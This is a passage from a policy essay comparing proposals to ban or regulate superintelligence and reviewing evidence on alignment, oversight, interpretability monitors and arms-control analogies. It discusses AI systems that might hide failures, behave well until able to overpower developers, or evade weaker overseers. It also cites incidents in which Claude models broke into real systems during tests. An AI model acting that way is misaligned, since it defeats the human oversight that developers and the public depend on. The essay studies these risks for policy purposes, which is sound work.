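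The Statement puts the burden of proof on developers, as the cluster munitions talks put it on governments that wanted an exception. But it does not specify who would judge the proof or what evidence should persuade scientists. The gene-editing community tried nearly the same approach. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to edit the genes of human embryos for pregnancy until the safety issues were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus". Little more than a year later, a committee of the US National Academies set out conditions for clinical trials, and critics complained that it had dropped the requirement for consensus. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, so the norm had some force, but no institution was responsible for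 deciding whether its conditions had been met.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also impose a pause on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter, and would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system.

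So the pause could end without any new evidence that AI is safe, since Congress would only have to fund a department and wait for it to write rules. Only a new law could end the ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". But the prohibition depends on what a system can do, so an aligned superintelligence would be just as illegal as a misaligned one. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly makes no exception for self-destructing mines.

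The definition has also changed. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while reports of the introduced bill mention only systems that exceed it. Both versions are much looser than the campaigners' definition, which requires a system to outperform all humans.

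The bill also bans any system with one "precursor" trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first of the six traits, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In their press release, the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, another listed trait. If the sponsors are right, the permanent part of the bill would outlaw existing products, although Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The magazine is libertarian and objects to the bill for other reasons, but its reading seems fair on this point.

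Some critics would accept a temporary ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) can imagine a pause of several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Support has also come from inside the AI companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games.

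In March, Sanders had proposed a different condition for lifting a ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation to safeguard the public from AI. Legislators would decide for themselves whether a law was good enough, so a weak one might end the moratorium.

#### Yudkowsky and Soares

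Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set the strictest standard for accepting aligned superintelligence as an alternative to a ban. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose the goals the systems end up with. It also argues that a superintelligence with goals slightly different from people's would have no reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for a worldwide halt to development, which governments would enforce, if necessary, by attacking illegal data centres.

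Their argument implies that a ban could end once researchers understood such systems well enough to succeed at the first attempt. They suggest that people might first need to make themselves more intelligent. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 aims to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, wording that leaves room for a later attempt. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts to talk or plan. He added that he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

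The table sets these conditions beside OpenAI's and those of the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would regulate AI without banning superintelligence.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would lift the restriction | Who decides | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Developers |
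| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | A new law | Congress | Opponents of the ban |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Development of advanced AI | A working department with rules | The department | Nobody during the pause, then developers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Progress towards superintelligence anywhere | Enough understanding to succeed the first time | Not specified | Developers |
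| OpenAI's 2025 position | Deployment of uncontrolled superintelligence | Robust alignment and control | Not specified, so in practice each company | Developers, to themselves |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Particular models that prove dangerous | A change that removes the danger | A federal regulator | Probably the regulator |

### Regulation without a ban

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before each release, which puts the burden on the developer. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies,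 make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Limits on growth could slow progress towards superintelligence without having to define it in law, and so avoid the trouble over precursor traits. They would also give developers and regulators more time to study each level of ability before models reach the next. But the regulator would depend on tests that models are increasingly able to detect, and most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its own value, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to order payment.

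Some supporters of a ban also support regulation. The Future of Life Institute, for example, signed a coalition letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published in September. The signatories ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and do not mention a ban. They object above all to companies setting their own rules, an objection that would apply even if the companies' alignment research were going well.

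### Evidence on alignment

The most encouraging recent result comes from AI systems that do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

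This supports the claim that capable models can speed up safety work, which is important to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments. But researchers already knew what each of the ten failures looked like and how to score it, so an agent could try many methods and keep whichever improved the score. With a superintelligence, the worry is largely about failures that nobody has identified or that the system hides.

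When no score is available, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing, and AI models are not yet good at this. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would average 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs it would reach 60 percent about one time in 25. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and the third scored below it, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. Differences of several points mean little in such a small sample, and people often disagree with the experts too.

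If that weakness persists, a company that automates its alignment research could have far more proposals than its staff can evaluate. It would then have to slow down or trust models that choose badly.

Developers could also try to check alignment directly, by reading a model's internal workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has worked on this for years, but in a December 2026 update, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These limits weaken the hope that someone could certify a superintelligence by inspection.

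Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. There is no agreed measure of alignment that would give a comparable rate, so nobody can show that safety is ahead of capability, as Safe Superintelligence promised it would be. The alignment of current models is probably improving faster than the methods for proving it.

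### From current models to far stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that evidence from current models will stop being reliable once an AI is strong enough to overpower its developers. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. An AI that recognised the difference could behave well until it was strong enough to overpower them.

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems can show deception and other relevant faults on a small scale, and researchers can learn which remedies fail. How much this helps depends on how gradually abilities grow. If each generation of models is only slightly stronger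 than the last, researchers can test remedies many times under conditions close to those of the critical try.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, tried to measure how well weak overseers can control strong systems. The researchers had a model at the level of GPT-2 label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. With an added technique that let GPT-4 rely on its own confident answers, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but well below its own ability. GPT-4 had also learned from human writing in which the right answers often appeared, and it had no reason to deceive its supervisor, but neither condition would necessarily hold for a superintelligence.

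*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. It studies a chain in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, using games in which one side tries to get something past the other. It estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger side in chess would score about 91 percent. The estimated success rate was 52 percent in a debate game but only 9 to 14 percent in the other three games, and it was lower against still stronger systems. Simple games may be a poor guide to real oversight, where the overseers can have many advantages, such as control over the other system's hardware. Still, the study does not support the assumption that methods that work on today's models will keep working as the gap in ability grows.

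A good test result on a current model is therefore useful mainly for judging that model and its near successors. A bad result is more informative about stronger systems, because it shows that a failure is possible and that existing training did not remove it. Stronger systems still may not share the failure, since some faults disappear as models understand instructions better.

### Comparisons with weapons

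Several advocates of restrictions borrow from arms control. Sanders and Casar compare their maximum penalty of 20 years in prison with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty cites nuclear and chemical weapons agreements as precedents. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support, even from hard-headed officials, but that the support may be shallow.

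Others think the comparison is misleading. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI is made of "math and code", which are far easier to obtain than plutonium. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation because they think these would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few organisations. They prefer making society more resilient.

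#### Benefits and the cost of delay

Landmines have no peaceful use, so banning them deprives civilians of almost nothing, but a ban on superintelligence could deprive them of large benefits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. A ban that leaves narrower systems legal would keep some of this benefit, as Casar says he wants, but possibly not most of it.

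In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates what people now alive would lose if superintelligence were delayed, counting only their interests. Somebody with 40 years left to live could expect about 1,400 if an aligned superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. By this measure, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everybody, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40.

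Building later may be less risky than building now, so the case for haste is weaker than that figure suggests. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if an aligned superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. A ten-year pause would have to lower a risk of 20 percent to about 14 percent to be worthwhile. That seems achievable if alignment research is making real progress and would continue during the pause. Bostrom favours moving quickly towards the technology and then possibly pausing briefly before full deployment. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a pause would only postpone the benefits.

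This gives a ban with an exit condition a clear advantage over a permanent one, and it makes the quality of research during a pause important. The developers reasonably argue that if researchers need ever more capable models to make progress, a pause at today's level could stop being useful within a few years. But current models already have enough unsolved problems to occupy researchers for some time, and a pause on training stronger models need not stop work on existing ones.

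#### Rivals who do not stop

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei made a related argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea of stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. The weapons treaties give this some support, since the states with the strongest military reasons to want mines stayed out of the ban or left it.

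Unlike a country that breaks a mine ban, one that breaks a superintelligence ban might end up with a system that nobody can control, including its own government. If leaders believe that, they have a selfish reason to comply. That incentive changes if they come to think alignment is solved, because they would then expect to gain more by cheating than any weapon could give them. A promising safer version could therefore weaken a ban before anyone had shown that the safer version worked. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. Until there is such an agreement, an American ban would bind only companies within American reach, though these include several of the leading developers.

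It is uncertain whether inspectors could verify compliance with an international ban. Training the largest models takes a lot of electricity and many advanced chips, which few factories can make. In the 2023 paper *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker compared the problem with nuclear inspections and concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear treaties had managed.

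More efficient algorithms also quickly weaken limits on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for four years, matching a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.6 × 10²³, a sixty-fourth as many. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into efficiency, which MIRI's draft treaty would do.

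#### Learning from a first failure

Evidence from actual use corrected the claims about safer weapons. Deminers counted unexploded M85 bomblets in Lebanon, and doctors in Northern Ireland counted injuries from plastic bullets. The makers' estimates had been wrong, but people survived to discover the errors, and negotiators could use the findings. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to investigate it. Even if that outcome is much less likely than they think, it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence of safety in advance than anyone demanded for bomblets.

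Most advance evidence about the safety of AI systems currently comes from their developers, who profit if the results look good. The makers of the M85 also reported on their own product and had the same financial interest, though Anthropic has published more unflattering results than they did.

Smaller failures may also come first. Sanders has warned of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which would be terrible but would leave survivors and records. The 1986 explosion led to changes in reactor design and new international agreements on nuclear safety. Christiano's view implies that similar warnings are likely, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough system to avoid giving any. The incidents of 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, were minor warnings. Those models left transcripts that investigators could read, but a system able to conceal its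 actions might not.
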